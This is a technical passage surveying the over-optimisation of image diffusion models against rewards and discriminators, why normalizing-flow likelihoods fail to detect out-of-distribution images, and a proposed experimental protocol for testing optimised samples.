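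Papers agree less on the cause. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the reward model's sharp local slopes. It reports less hacking when the gradients come from a version of the reward model flattened with respect to both the image and the model's weights. This version resembles the adversarially trained classifiers, whose gradients lie more along the manifold. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes the problem to using one reward signal at every denoising step, and shows the repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns in sample images.

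### Discriminators in fast image generators

Current image generators also train against discriminators that keep learning. An ordinary diffusion model takes dozens of steps to generate an image, and distillation trains a student model to generate one in one to four steps. If the student learned the average of the images that a noisy input could become, its pictures would be blurry, and a discriminator can detect that blur.

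*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes two of the main methods. Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD) trains the student both to match a teacher and to fool a discriminator. Latent adversarial diffusion distillation (LADD) applies the adversarial training to compressed image codes and uses images generated by the teacher. FLUX Schnell, a widely used fast generator, was trained with LADD, according to its public description. Adversarial post-training (APT) first prepares a one-step generator by other means and then trains it against a discriminator. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) also lists D2O, which fine-tunes a diffusion model using only the adversarial objective. *ROAD* (2026) extends that approach from small benchmarks to large text-to-image models.

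These discriminators are only partly co-trained. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes the common design as a frozen copy of a diffusion model with small trainable networks on top. The trainable networks can learn to reject new faults only if the frozen model represents them. Two images with identical frozen features get the same score however long training continues, so a generator could in principle drift in directions that the features don't capture.

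The choice of images given to the discriminator as real also matters. The same paper compares two versions of a two-step student, one trained against external real images and the other against images from its eight-step teacher, and adopts the teacher's images on the basis of sample pictures. A discriminator trained this way compares the student with the teacher, so it doesn't push the student to correct faults that the teacher shares. *Stable Audio 3* (2026), which applies adversarial post-training to sound, lists as an advantage of training on real recordings that the result doesn't depend on the teacher's quality.

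The failures that developers report differ from those of fixed rewards. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) focuses on instability. It calls one-step distillation extremely difficult, and its method starts with a separate stage of adversarial training on images generated by the teacher. One of its discriminators receives the student's output only after noise is added, much as Arjovsky and Bottou proposed for distributions that do not overlap.

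*Flash-DMD* (2025) reports that the generator's output narrowed towards simple or blurry images, but attributes this to another part of the training, a loss based on KL(generated, data), which hardly penalises a generator for failing to produce some kinds of real images. Adding a discriminator that compares finished pictures with real ones counteracted the narrowing, although much of the evidence is visual. Training on a fixed reward, by contrast, tends to cause this kind of loss of coverage.

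The theory of the optimal discriminator predicts this difference, since only a co-trained discriminator's score falls when the generator repeats an image too often. A co-trained discriminator should also learn to reject saturated colours or duplicated limbs once they distinguish generated images from real ones, as far as its features and its set of real images allow.

The published results fit this account but do not isolate co-training as the cause. ADD and *Flash-DMD* combine the discriminator with other losses that also keep the student close to its teacher. A preference reward differs from a co-trained discriminator both in being fixed and in what it measures. Farnia and Ozdaglar's runs with and without a frozen discriminator are a cleaner comparison, but no one seems to have repeated them on a large text-to-image model while measuring precision and recall throughout.

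## Can the likelihood of a flow tell whether an image lies outside the natural images?

A flow trained on natural images by maximum likelihood computes an exact density for any image. This seems a more principled check than most quality scores for guided and reward-trained generators, which come from networks that can miss some flaws themselves, but an optimised sample may leave the natural images without getting a low density. Experiments since 2018 have found that many images unlike the training data get a higher density than new photographs of the kind the flow was trained on.

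### House numbers score higher than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers and learned mixtures of the colour channels, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed its likelihood for SVHN's photographs of house numbers, which are the same size. An appendix does the same for random noise and a plain grey image.

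| Images | Bits per dimension (lower is more likely) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Plain grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

A gap of 1.075 bits per value, over 3,072 values, makes the density of a typical house-number image about 10^994 times that of a typical test image. The house-number images scored higher as a group, so a few outliers cannot explain the result.

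The same thing happened with other data. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing, gave new clothing pictures 2.958 bits per dimension and handwritten digits 1.833, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. One trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods than ImageNet test images. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, also gave higher likelihoods to images from datasets they weren't trained on. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Stopping the CIFAR-10 flow's training early would not have helped, because house numbers scored higher throughout, and averaging five separately trained flows hardly changed the gap.

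Yet flows trained on CIFAR-10 do not seem to generate house numbers, even though they can give them a higher density than photographs of dogs. This is possible if house numbers fill very little volume. A Glow trained on house numbers gives new ones an average of 2.057 bits per dimension. Its total probability cannot exceed 1, so the region with that density has a volume of at most 2^(2.057 × 3,072), measured in cubes one brightness level wide. The CIFAR-10 flow's density there is 2^(−2.389 × 3,072), so its probability of generating a house number is at most 2^(−1,020), or about 1 in 10^307. This estimate treats all house numbers as having the average score, but the margin is very large.

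### Smaller variance

A flow's log-likelihood is the log density of the latent vector plus a volume term for how much the flow stretches space around the image. In Glow, images of house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first term and much higher on the second. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version whose volume term is the same for every image, but it still assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers.

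They explained this version with an approximation that they call crude. Suppose two sets of images have the same average image. The difference between their average log-likelihoods is then roughly half the curvature of the log density times the difference between their variances, summed over all directions. In the constant-volume flow the log density curves downwards, so images that vary less around the average score higher. Summed over the pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 but only 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers. The predicted advantage of house numbers is

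(12.3·α₁² + 6.5·α₂² + 14.5·α₃²) / (2σ²),

where the α values depend on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the latent distribution. This can never be negative, whatever the weights. In the words of Nalisnick and colleagues, the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance. The account also predicts that moving all pixel values towards middle grey should raise an image's likelihood, and in their tests it did.

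The variance argument correctly predicts the direction of the gap, but perhaps not its size. A spherical Gaussian with CIFAR-10's total variance would assign house numbers a log-likelihood about 270 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images, or 0.13 bits per dimension. The gap in the ordinary Glow is eight times as large. This Gaussian ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together, and a flow gains most of its likelihood from modelling that.

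### Predictable pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined what individual coupling layers learn. A large log scale s raises the volume term, but it also magnifies the errors that remain after the shift t is applied to the pixel values that the layer changes, which lowers the density of the latent vector. The likelihood therefore rises most when t accurately predicts those values from the pixels that the layer leaves unchanged. If the errors have a spread of r, the best s is −log r, so halving the errors adds 0.69 nats per value. If prediction accuracy alone explained a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension, the errors on house numbers would be about half as large.

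In many layers of a flow, the visible and hidden pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the flow can predict a hidden pixel from its neighbours. This works for almost any image with smooth areas. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, and one trained on ImageNet did the same for celebrity faces.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious mechanism in a flow trained on images of clothing, whose layers alternately masked the top and bottom halves of the image. Given a digit, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two reconstructed the masked half almost perfectly, although the flow had not been trained on digits and half a digit does not determine the other half. The first layer must have stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. This mechanism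 raises the likelihood of images in general, not only of clothing.

When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained flows to separate two datasets, the flows gave one a high likelihood and the other a low one, so these flows are expressive enough to tell the datasets apart. Maximum likelihood training on one dataset doesn't lead to that solution, because it never directly penalises the flow for placing density on any particular kind of image from outside that dataset.

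Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, studied the same problem by measuring an image's complexity as its compressed file size divided by its number of pixel values. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging neighbouring pixels and more complex by adding noise, and made a second set of images by averaging random noise over blocks of different sizes. In all five flow architectures they tested, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the region of highest density. Simpler images also had a higher volume term, the other part of the likelihood, in the three architectures where that term varies.

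This largely agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues, since images compress well when their pixels can be predicted from one another. The latent vectors of house numbers have lengths close to 55.4, the same as those of CIFAR-10 images, so even distance from the centre of the latent space doesn't separate the two. Osada and colleagues suggest that house numbers would lie far outside the shell at this distance if their simplicity didn't happen to pull them back onto it. This account is harder to test, because no measurement shows where they would lie without that pull.

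### Is the model wrong?

One response to the 2018 results is to accept the high densities that the models assign to house numbers and look at the typical set instead. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that the models are wrong. They reason that nobody expects to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws. If the supports of the two image distributions do not overlap, the true density at a house number is zero, and any positive value is an error. They acknowledge that the assumption of separate supports cannot be tested.

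They show how small such an error can be with an example. Suppose there are a million equally probable natural images and 10,000 foreign ones, and a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million of each natural image. Yet the model's negative log-likelihood on natural images rises by only 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83, and 99% of its samples are still natural. With only 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them more probable than a natural image.

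If the CIFAR-10 flow gives all house numbers together a probability of at most 1 in 10^307, its error on them is no larger than that. No test set could reveal so small an error through the likelihood of natural images, and maximum-likelihood training would do almost nothing to correct it. The error hypothesis and the typical-set hypothesis then lead to the same predictions about everything the flow generates and about how well it fits new photographs.

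Zhang and colleagues also object that, if supports do overlap, even the true density may be a poor detector. They treated one trained Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them. They then used each density to tell the first flow's images from photographs of celebrities. An image from the first flow scored higher than a celebrity photograph 96% of the time under the true density and 98% under the second flow, although the second flow fitted the data worse. They present this as an awkward consequence of assuming overlap. The result also means that a better likelihood on natural images doesn't guarantee better detection of other images.

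### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even an exactly correct density cannot guarantee that unusual images are detected. Rewriting an image's pixel values with an invertible formula leaves the image itself unchanged, so a sound test for unusual images should give the same answer before and after. A test based on density can give different answers, because density depends on how the coordinates stretch or compress each region.

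In one dimension, a change of coordinates can remove all differences in density. The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability of a value below x, and its slope F′(x) is the density p(x). With u = F(x) as the new coordinate, the density of u is p(x)/F′(x) = p(x)/p(x) = 1 at every point.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that small values are rare. Then F(x) = x². The table also includes a third coordinate, x⁴, which compresses small values even more.

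| Value of x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The chance of a value below 0.1 is 1% in all three cases, but judged by density, such values would seem rare in the first, ordinary in the second and extremely common in the third. Checking whether a value lies in the typical set doesn't help in the second case either, because every point has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh extend the construction to many dimensions by applying it to one coordinate at a time, conditional on the earlier ones. They also show how to choose coordinates that give each point any desired density.

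Switching between ordinary ways of storing photographs also changes their log densities. Image files usually store brightness on a curve, with the amount of light roughly proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2. Converting stored values to amounts of light raises the log density of a uniformly dark image, at a tenth of the maximum stored value, by about 8,100 nats relative to a uniformly bright one at nine tenths. This is more than three times the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10.

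Zhang and colleagues reply that a point outside the support of the data distribution stays outside it in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh's construction assumes a positive density everywhere, so it does not apply to images that natural photography could never produce. This reply supports the idea that an image can lie outside the support, but not the use of a flow's likelihood to detect this. A flow has positive density at every image, so a change of coordinates can always reorder its densities.

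### Manifold overfitting

If natural images lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than pixel space, their distribution has no density in pixel space, and maximum likelihood has a different problem. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with data that take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow Gaussian of width σ at each value and has to learn the weights of the two Gaussians.

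At any fixed small width σ, the correct weights give the highest likelihood, on average 0.58 nats more than weights of 0.8 and 0.2. But halving σ adds 0.69 nats, so a model with those wrong weights and half the width has a higher likelihood than the correct one. Since σ can shrink forever, the likelihood can grow without limit whatever the weights are. A variational autoencoder trained on this example put 53% of its probability on the positive side instead of 70%.

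Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth surfaces. For any well-behaved distribution along the surface, even one that doesn't match the data, there is a sequence of models that approaches it while their density goes to infinity at every point of the surface and to zero away from it. They call this manifold overfitting, because the model learns the surface but not the distribution of the data along it.

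In many dimensions, a model can gain a lot of likelihood by concentrating more narrowly around the surface where the data lie. Around a 26-dimensional surface in CIFAR-10's pixel space, halving the model's width adds 3,046·log 2, or about 2,111 nats, to the log-likelihood. A model that makes an image a thousand times too rare loses only 6.9 nats on that image, and it can recover them by becoming 0.23% narrower. Training on images with added noise prevents infinite likelihoods, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues still found manifold overfitting in experiments where the data lay close to a surface rather than exactly on it.

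Manifold overfitting would be fairly harmless when the goal is to detect samples that have left the data manifold. A model that had learned the right surface would give a low density to everything away from it, even if it was wrong about which natural images are common. The results on house numbers suggest that the flows tested so far have not come close to learning this surface. A high density under these flows proves neither that an image is common nor that it is near the surface.

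### Which images have the highest density?

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest density. They could compute densities because the model's sampling process has a deterministic version that works as a continuous normalising flow. To find high-density images, they took a partly denoised sample and finished denoising it without the fresh noise that a sampler normally adds. For Gaussian data, this gives almost exactly the most probable clean image. For photographs it is an approximation, but on CIFAR-10 none of the 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image had a higher density, at any noise level they tried.

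On larger pictures of faces, churches and ImageNet objects, stopping the randomness early gave blank images, stopping it midway gave pictures like cartoon drawings, and stopping it late gave blurry photographs. All had higher densities than ordinary samples, although Karczewski and colleagues say that the training data contained no cartoons. Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2024) had similarly observed that pasting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood under a flow-based model.

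Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 test photographs of faces at several strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across the 1,344 sharp and blurred images, those with less information, measured by compressed file size, tended to have higher likelihoods (a correlation of −0.97). The heavily blurred images probably account for much of this correlation, so it may be weaker among sharp photographs.

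A flow may be right to assign a high density to a blurred face. Even under the true distribution, a face with its fine detail averaged out can have a higher density than any ordinary face, like the centre of a Gaussian, although almost every real face has texture. The typical-set explanation fits this case well. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for house numbers, because hardly anyone would count them as unusual pictures of animals or vehicles.

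The preference for simple images could also arise because photographs lie on several surfaces of different dimensions, as Brown and colleagues argued. With noise of width σ in D-dimensional pixel space, a d-dimensional piece of the data with length L in each dimension has a volume of about L^d·σ^(D−d). If two equally common pieces have 20 and 40 dimensions, and L is 256 times σ, the log density is about 111 nats higher on the 20-dimensional piece. Halving the noise widens the difference by another 14 nats. Density therefore depends on both how common a kind of image is and how many ways it can vary, so a fixed threshold would treat simple and complex natural images differently. This doesn't refute the idea that photographs are low-dimensional, but it fits poorly with a single surface on which all of them have similar densities.

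A method that learns densities at many noise levels could measure this directly. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) builds on one such method, dual score matching (Guth and colleagues, 2025). A network learns the negative log density of noisy images by matching its slopes with respect to the image and the noise level. When the noise is very strong, the distribution is nearly a known Gaussian, which fixes the scale of the density. The network doesn't have to be invertible, so it avoids the coupling layers that Kirichenko and colleagues criticised. Near a d-dimensional surface, the log density rises by (D − d)·log 2 each time weak noise is halved, so the slope with respect to the noise level would also give an estimate of the local dimension.

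It remains open whether the newest flows, such as TarFlow and STARFlow, fail in the same way, because the likelihood tests described here used older flows and, in Karczewski and colleagues' case, diffusion models. PixelCNN, which predicts single pixels much as TarFlow predicts patches, also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers. TarFlow's better likelihoods don't show that it avoids the failure, since they could come from better prediction of local detail. STARFlow models compressed codes instead of pixels, which might help, because Kirichenko and colleagues detected outlying images better when they trained flows on features that carry information about an image's content. However, an autoencoder's codes may contain less of that information than the features they used.

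### Reading the score of an optimised sample

When a flow trained on photographs scores images optimised against a discriminator or a reward, a high likelihood means that the pixels are easy to predict from one another. A natural photograph can score highly, but so can a blurred one, a cartoon, a house number or a grey square. A score far above those of nearly all new photographs is evidence that the sample is unnatural, because it suggests that the optimiser has removed detail. A reward that simplifies scenes, as Hong and colleagues' object-detection reward did, could therefore raise the likelihood while making the pictures less natural.

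A low likelihood is more informative when compared with the likelihoods of photographs not used to train the flow. If only one such photograph in a thousand has as low a likelihood as the sample, the sample is unusual at the one-in-a-thousand level, even if the flow's density is badly wrong or the coordinates are odd. The noisy patterns from unconstrained gradient ascent would probably fail this comparison, since random noise scored 15.773 bits per dimension against 3.464 for photographs.

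However, an unusually low likelihood does not show that the image has left the support, because natural pictures of gravel or dense leaves are also hard to predict. Noise that most people would hardly notice can also lower the likelihood. A score of 3.464 bits per dimension corresponds to Gaussian prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 2.7 of the 256 brightness levels. Adding independent noise of that size to every pixel value would worsen the score by roughly 0.7 bits per dimension.

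A score in the usual range doesn't prove that an image is natural either. Zhang and colleagues prove that every test based on a single number misses some kinds of out-of-distribution image. In one example, they move each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, which leaves the distribution of log densities exactly the same. An average over many samples can hide even more. Noisy images lower the average and blurred images raise it, so a generator that produces both could match the average score of real photographs.

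## How would one build a flow-based test for optimised samples?

A flow assigns higher likelihood to smooth, predictable pixels, so a test for optimised samples needs other measurements as well. Researchers developed the existing measurements to detect unfamiliar photographs, attacks on classifiers or AI-generated images, but one can also track them while an optimiser raises a sample's score.

### Typicality in batches

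A typicality test flags an image if its negative log-likelihood is far above or below the average for photographs. It is weak for single images because photographs vary so much. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) therefore test batches, comparing a batch's average negative log-likelihood with the average for photographs.

As an invented example, suppose that photographs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension and that optimisation worsens every score by 0.3. For a single image, the shift is half a standard deviation, and a test that wrongly flags 5% of photographs would catch only about 8% of optimised images. The average of 25 images has a standard error of 0.6/√25 = 0.12, so the same shift is 2.5 standard errors, and the test would catch about 70% of optimised batches. The 25 images have to be independent, so they cannot be snapshots of one photograph during its optimisation.

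If optimisation instead worsened half the scores by 0.3 and improved the other half by 0.3, the average would stay the same. The standard deviation would rise from 0.6 to 0.67, but it would take about 200 images to detect that rise as clearly as the shift in the batch of 25. The test should therefore compare the whole distribution of scores.

When the optimiser starts from photographs, one can also compare each image with its own starting point, which removes most of the variation between photographs. If the changes in score varied by only 0.1 bits, a shift of 0.3 bits would stand out in a single image. Such a shift would show that the image has changed, but its score could still be normal for a photograph.

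### Errors in the inversion

One can test typicality in a flow's latent space by measuring the length of the latent vector, which should be about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* that this test misses some adversarial examples almost completely. In one case, two parts of the latent vector were unusual, but their deviations cancelled out and left its total length normal.

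They therefore used the flow's reconstruction error. Mapping an image x to its latent vector f(x) and back should return exactly x, but computers round numbers. If δ_z and δ_x are the rounding errors in the two directions, and L is the steepness of the inverse mapping near the image, then

‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ L·‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖.

Osada and colleagues argue that the density changes abruptly near the data manifold, which makes the flow steep there and magnifies rounding errors for images just off it. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the error, so errors off the manifold can be large but need not be. More precise arithmetic would shrink the errors, so scores are comparable only within one implementation.

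To strengthen the signal, they add a typicality penalty. Before mapping the latent vector z back, they move it towards the typical length √d by

λ·((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)²,

where d is the number of pixel values and λ is 50 for CIFAR-10. The stronger of two versions of one attack produced latent vectors with a median length of 63.87, which the penalty moves by about 1.16. It moves a vector of length 56.4, only one unit too long, by just 0.016.

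They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 1,024 images of each of the other kinds. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image of the other kind gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Images compared with CIFAR-10 | Latent length | Reconstruction error | Error with penalty |
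|---|---|---|---|
| Attack changing values by up to 2 of 256 levels | 75.2% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| Same attack, up to 8 levels | 99.0% | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| Attack that keeps the total change small | 51.1% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| Random noise, slightly smoothed | 54.8% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 84.2% | 94.2% | 95.7% |

On full-size ImageNet photographs, the penalised error averaged 95.9%. These are good results for changes that people can hardly see. But the TinyImageNet images in the last row of the table are ordinary photographs, and they score about as high as the attacked images. A high score therefore means that an image is unlike the CIFAR-10 collection, perhaps only because of its subject or how it was resized.

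The comparison also includes pure noise, but no photographs with random noise added at the same strength as the attacks. Even faint noise lowers the likelihood a flow assigns to an image, so the test might be detecting any added noise rather than something specific to optimisation.

### Distance from a learned surface

Likelihood combines how far an image is from the data with how common such images are. Brehmer and Cranmer's M-flow measures the two separately. It divides the latent vector into coordinates u along a learned surface and coordinates v that lead off it, so the surface consists of all images with v = 0. To test an image x, one computes its u and v, sets v to zero and maps the result back to an image x′. The distance ‖x − x′‖ is an estimate of how far x is from the surface, though the true distance may be smaller because x′ need not be the nearest point. The density at x′ measures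 how common that part of the surface is.

Maximum likelihood alone can produce the wrong surface. If the data lie along a vertical line, the model can learn a horizontal one, project every data point to the same place and concentrate unlimited density there. Brehmer and Cranmer therefore fit the surface by minimising the distance ‖x − x′‖ between each data point and its projection, and use likelihood only to learn the density along the surface.

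Brehmer and Cranmer tested detection on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, with outliers made by adding noise to ordinary points. The best M-flow trained in this way reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 99.0% for an ordinary flow's likelihood. So the advantage of an M-flow is that it can show which of the two failures has occurred, not that it detects outliers better. Two versions trained instead with an approximation to the Wasserstein distance reached only 65% and 58%, though they suspect poor tuning.

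Photographs are harder to test because nobody knows the dimension of the manifold they lie on. Brehmer and Cranmer chose 512 dimensions for real faces, and an ordinary flow still generated more realistic pictures than their M-flow. In a simpler example with data on a circle, the learned curve departed from the circle where there were few training points. A test based on an M-flow could therefore misclassify a rare kind of photograph as off-manifold.

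*Normalizing Flows Across Dimensions* (Cunningham, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) introduces a noisy injective flow, which adds Gaussian noise around a learned surface so that every image has a density. Reducing the noise after training generates images closer to the surface. On celebrity faces, a 64-dimensional surface with tuned noise improved the FID from 63.1 to 31.0. On CIFAR-10, surfaces of 64 to 512 dimensions gave FIDs between 77.5 and 80.2, about the same as the ordinary flow's 78.6, and images generated exactly on the surface looked worse. Cunningham and colleagues suggest CIFAR-10 probably doesn't satisfy the manifold hypothesis. It could also lie on several separate pieces, which one connected surface fits poorly. They did not test detection, but their results suggest trying this kind of measurement on faces first.

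Postels, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *ManiFlow*, avoid choosing a dimension. They train an ordinary flow on data with a little added noise, and show that its likelihood peaks near the original surface if the noise is small and the data are spread fairly evenly. Starting from a noisy point x₀, they minimise

−log p(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

which raises the likelihood but penalises moving far from x₀. The distance moved could serve as an estimate of the distance to the surface. For photographs, though, this is risky. Karczewski and colleagues found that blurring raises likelihood, so the procedure might remove real detail and count it as distance.

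### Local intrinsic dimension

In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues proposed combining likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a model's images can vary near a given image. One can estimate this number from how quickly the log density rises as weak added noise is reduced.

The local dimension helps interpret a high likelihood, because images that vary in fewer directions can have a higher density without being more common. A high likelihood with a low local dimension may therefore mean an optimiser has removed detail. A photograph of a clear sky would give a similar result, so an optimised image should be compared with photographs of about the same local dimension. The dimension estimate depends on the model's densities, so errors in those densities can affect it.

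### Flows on the features of another network

A flow can model the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image, rather than the pixels. *CLIP-Flow* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this to detect AI-generated images. It takes features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and reduces them to 128 numbers.

When Yuan and colleagues trained the flow only on photographs, its average precision over 19 test sets was 54.2%, hardly better than guessing. It was about 35% on three sets from the image generator Glide, so the flow tended to assign higher likelihood to the generated pictures than to the photographs. They suggest that photographs are too varied for the flow to model well. Another possible reason is that CLIP's features mostly describe a picture's content, which a good generator reproduces.

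Average precision rose to 95.6% when the flow was also trained to give a low likelihood to photographs with some spatial frequencies removed. Training with noisy photographs instead gave 86.8%, and training with smoothed ones gave 76.3%.

In *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025), Zhang, Nie and colleagues use DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. Their basic method, ConV, makes small random changes to an image, such as slight blurring or a colour shift, and measures how much its features change. They expect these changes to move a photograph along the data manifold and leave its features almost the same, while the features of generated images change more. Without training on generated images, ConV reached an average AUROC of 87.1% on images from nine ImageNet generators. With smaller versions of DINOv2 it reached only 62.8% and 78.6%, so the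 result depends heavily on the feature network.

A second method, F-ConV, adds a flow trained on photographs and generated images. It reached 93.8%, about the same as the best competing detector's 93.7%, and 91.7% on frames from the video generator Sora. The natural images in the Sora test came from a web collection, so differences in video compression might have made the task easier.

The successful versions of both methods train the flow to raise the average log p on photographs and lower it on altered or generated images. A GAN critic has the same kind of objective, with its score in place of log p, so a flow trained this way is better understood as a discriminator than as a density model of photographs. Both methods can detect generated images, but they could be doing so from compression or resizing traces alone, so detection does not prove that an image lies off the data manifold.

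### A protocol

The protocol below combines these published parts. Osada and colleagues' experiment already includes some of them: a flow trained only on photographs, held-out photographs, noise images and attacks of different strengths. But it compares finished images instead of following them during optimisation, and it has no robust classifier, discriminator or latent search.

One should train the main flow by maximum likelihood on photographs alone. Grover and colleagues' flows became far too thin when trained against a critic, and a flow trained on generated images would detect whatever distinguished those images. An M-flow trained on the same photographs would measure a sample's distance from the surface. Brehmer and Cranmer's artificial faces could calibrate this measurement, because they were made by varying only 2 or 64 of a GAN's latent variables. One can move these faces off their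 surface by a known amount and check that the measured distance rises.

The optimisation then runs in four separate arms, with every measurement repeated as the pressure increases:

- **Standard classifier.** Gradient ascent changes the pixels of many different photographs to raise a class score.
- **Robust classifier.** The same photographs and total changes, but with an adversarially trained classifier. A smaller departure here would support the view that the classifier's gradient matters more than optimisation as such.
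- **Co-trained discriminator.** A generator trains against a discriminator that keeps learning from its newest samples, while a copy of the generator trains against a frozen copy of the discriminator. This repeats Farnia and Ozdaglar's comparison with better measurements.
- **Latent search.** An optimiser searches a fixed generator's latent vectors for a high score, once freely and once with their length kept typical.

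In the two classifier arms, each optimised image needs a control image changed by the same total amount in a random direction. Almost all of a random change leads off a thin manifold, so the control is itself off the manifold. If an optimised image is closer to the manifold than its control, it moved partly along the manifold but may still have left it.

A second control should change the photograph while keeping it natural, for example by slightly changing its brightness or shifting it by a whole pixel. If these changes raise the suspicion scores as much as optimisation does, the test is responding to any alteration. Held-out photographs set the normal range, and they should come from more than one collection because Osada and colleagues' test also flagged ordinary photographs from TinyImageNet. For the latent search, the natural comparison is random latent vectors.

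Taking many measurements also produces false alarms. Eight measurements at 20 stages in four arms make 640 comparisons, and a 5% threshold would flag about 32 of them even if there were no real effect. Researchers should therefore choose the main measurement and its threshold in advance, and check the false-alarm rate on new photographs.

Finally, one should repeat the experiment with a second flow of a different design. One should then train an independent discriminator from scratch on some of the optimised samples and photographs, and test whether it can tell the remaining samples from the remaining photographs. Danihelka and colleagues used a critic in this way to check their flows.

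### How to read the results

Two quantities from the M-flow largely distinguish the two failures. The distance ‖x − x′‖ shows whether samples have left the surface, and the distribution of the coordinates u shows which parts of the surface they occupy.

| Distance from the surface | Coordinates along the surface | Other measurements | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above that of nearly all photographs | Any | Likelihood low, penalised error high | Samples have left the data, probably through added fine detail |
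| Normal | Concentrated in a few regions | Single images look normal | Coverage failure |
| Normal | Concentrated or normal | Likelihood unusually high, local dimension low | Samples have lost detail and may lie outside the typical set |
| Normal | Normal | Independent discriminator separates the samples | A difference that the flows miss, possibly only a processing trace |
| High under one flow, normal under another | Any | Mixed | No conclusion about the samples |

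The first two patterns can occur together. A generator might produce the same unnatural picture repeatedly, so its samples would lie far from the surface and have almost no variation in u.

If the only failure is in coverage, every sample may pass every test of individual images. Only the distribution of u, or recall measured in a separate feature space, would reveal what is missing. In the classifier arms, this failure would appear as many different photographs turning into nearly the same picture.

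The third pattern is the hardest to interpret. A blurred face may lie close to the learned surface because the M-flow reproduces fine detail poorly. In that case, a person or an independent discriminator may notice the blur even though the distance is normal. Comparing the optimised samples with deliberately blurred photographs would show how well the measurements detect lost detail.

If a departure appears in both flows, grows with optimisation pressure and is larger than in the brightness and shift controls, that is good evidence that optimisation caused it. A normal result is weaker evidence that there was no departure, because it only rules out departures that the tests can detect.

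### Shared blind spots

The test becomes circular when the flow uses the same features as the score being optimised. Suppose an optimiser finds an unnatural image whose CLIP features exactly match those of a dog photograph. A classifier built on CLIP gives both images the same score, and a flow built on CLIP gives them the same likelihood, however well it has learned the distribution of natural features.

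Many such images can exist because CLIP-Flow reduces 224-by-224 colour pictures, with 150,528 pixel values, to 128 numbers. Around any picture there are therefore at least 150,400 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves those numbers the same, to a first approximation. Most of these directions must lead off the data manifold if it has as few dimensions as the usual estimates suggest.

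A different feature network reduces the problem but may not remove it. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images also fooled a second classifier, so networks of different designs can share errors. A flow on pixels is safer in one respect, because it is invertible and cannot map two different images to the same latent vector. However, it can still give both images the same likelihood, and it can miss off-manifold images with predictable pixels because it tends to give them high likelihoods.

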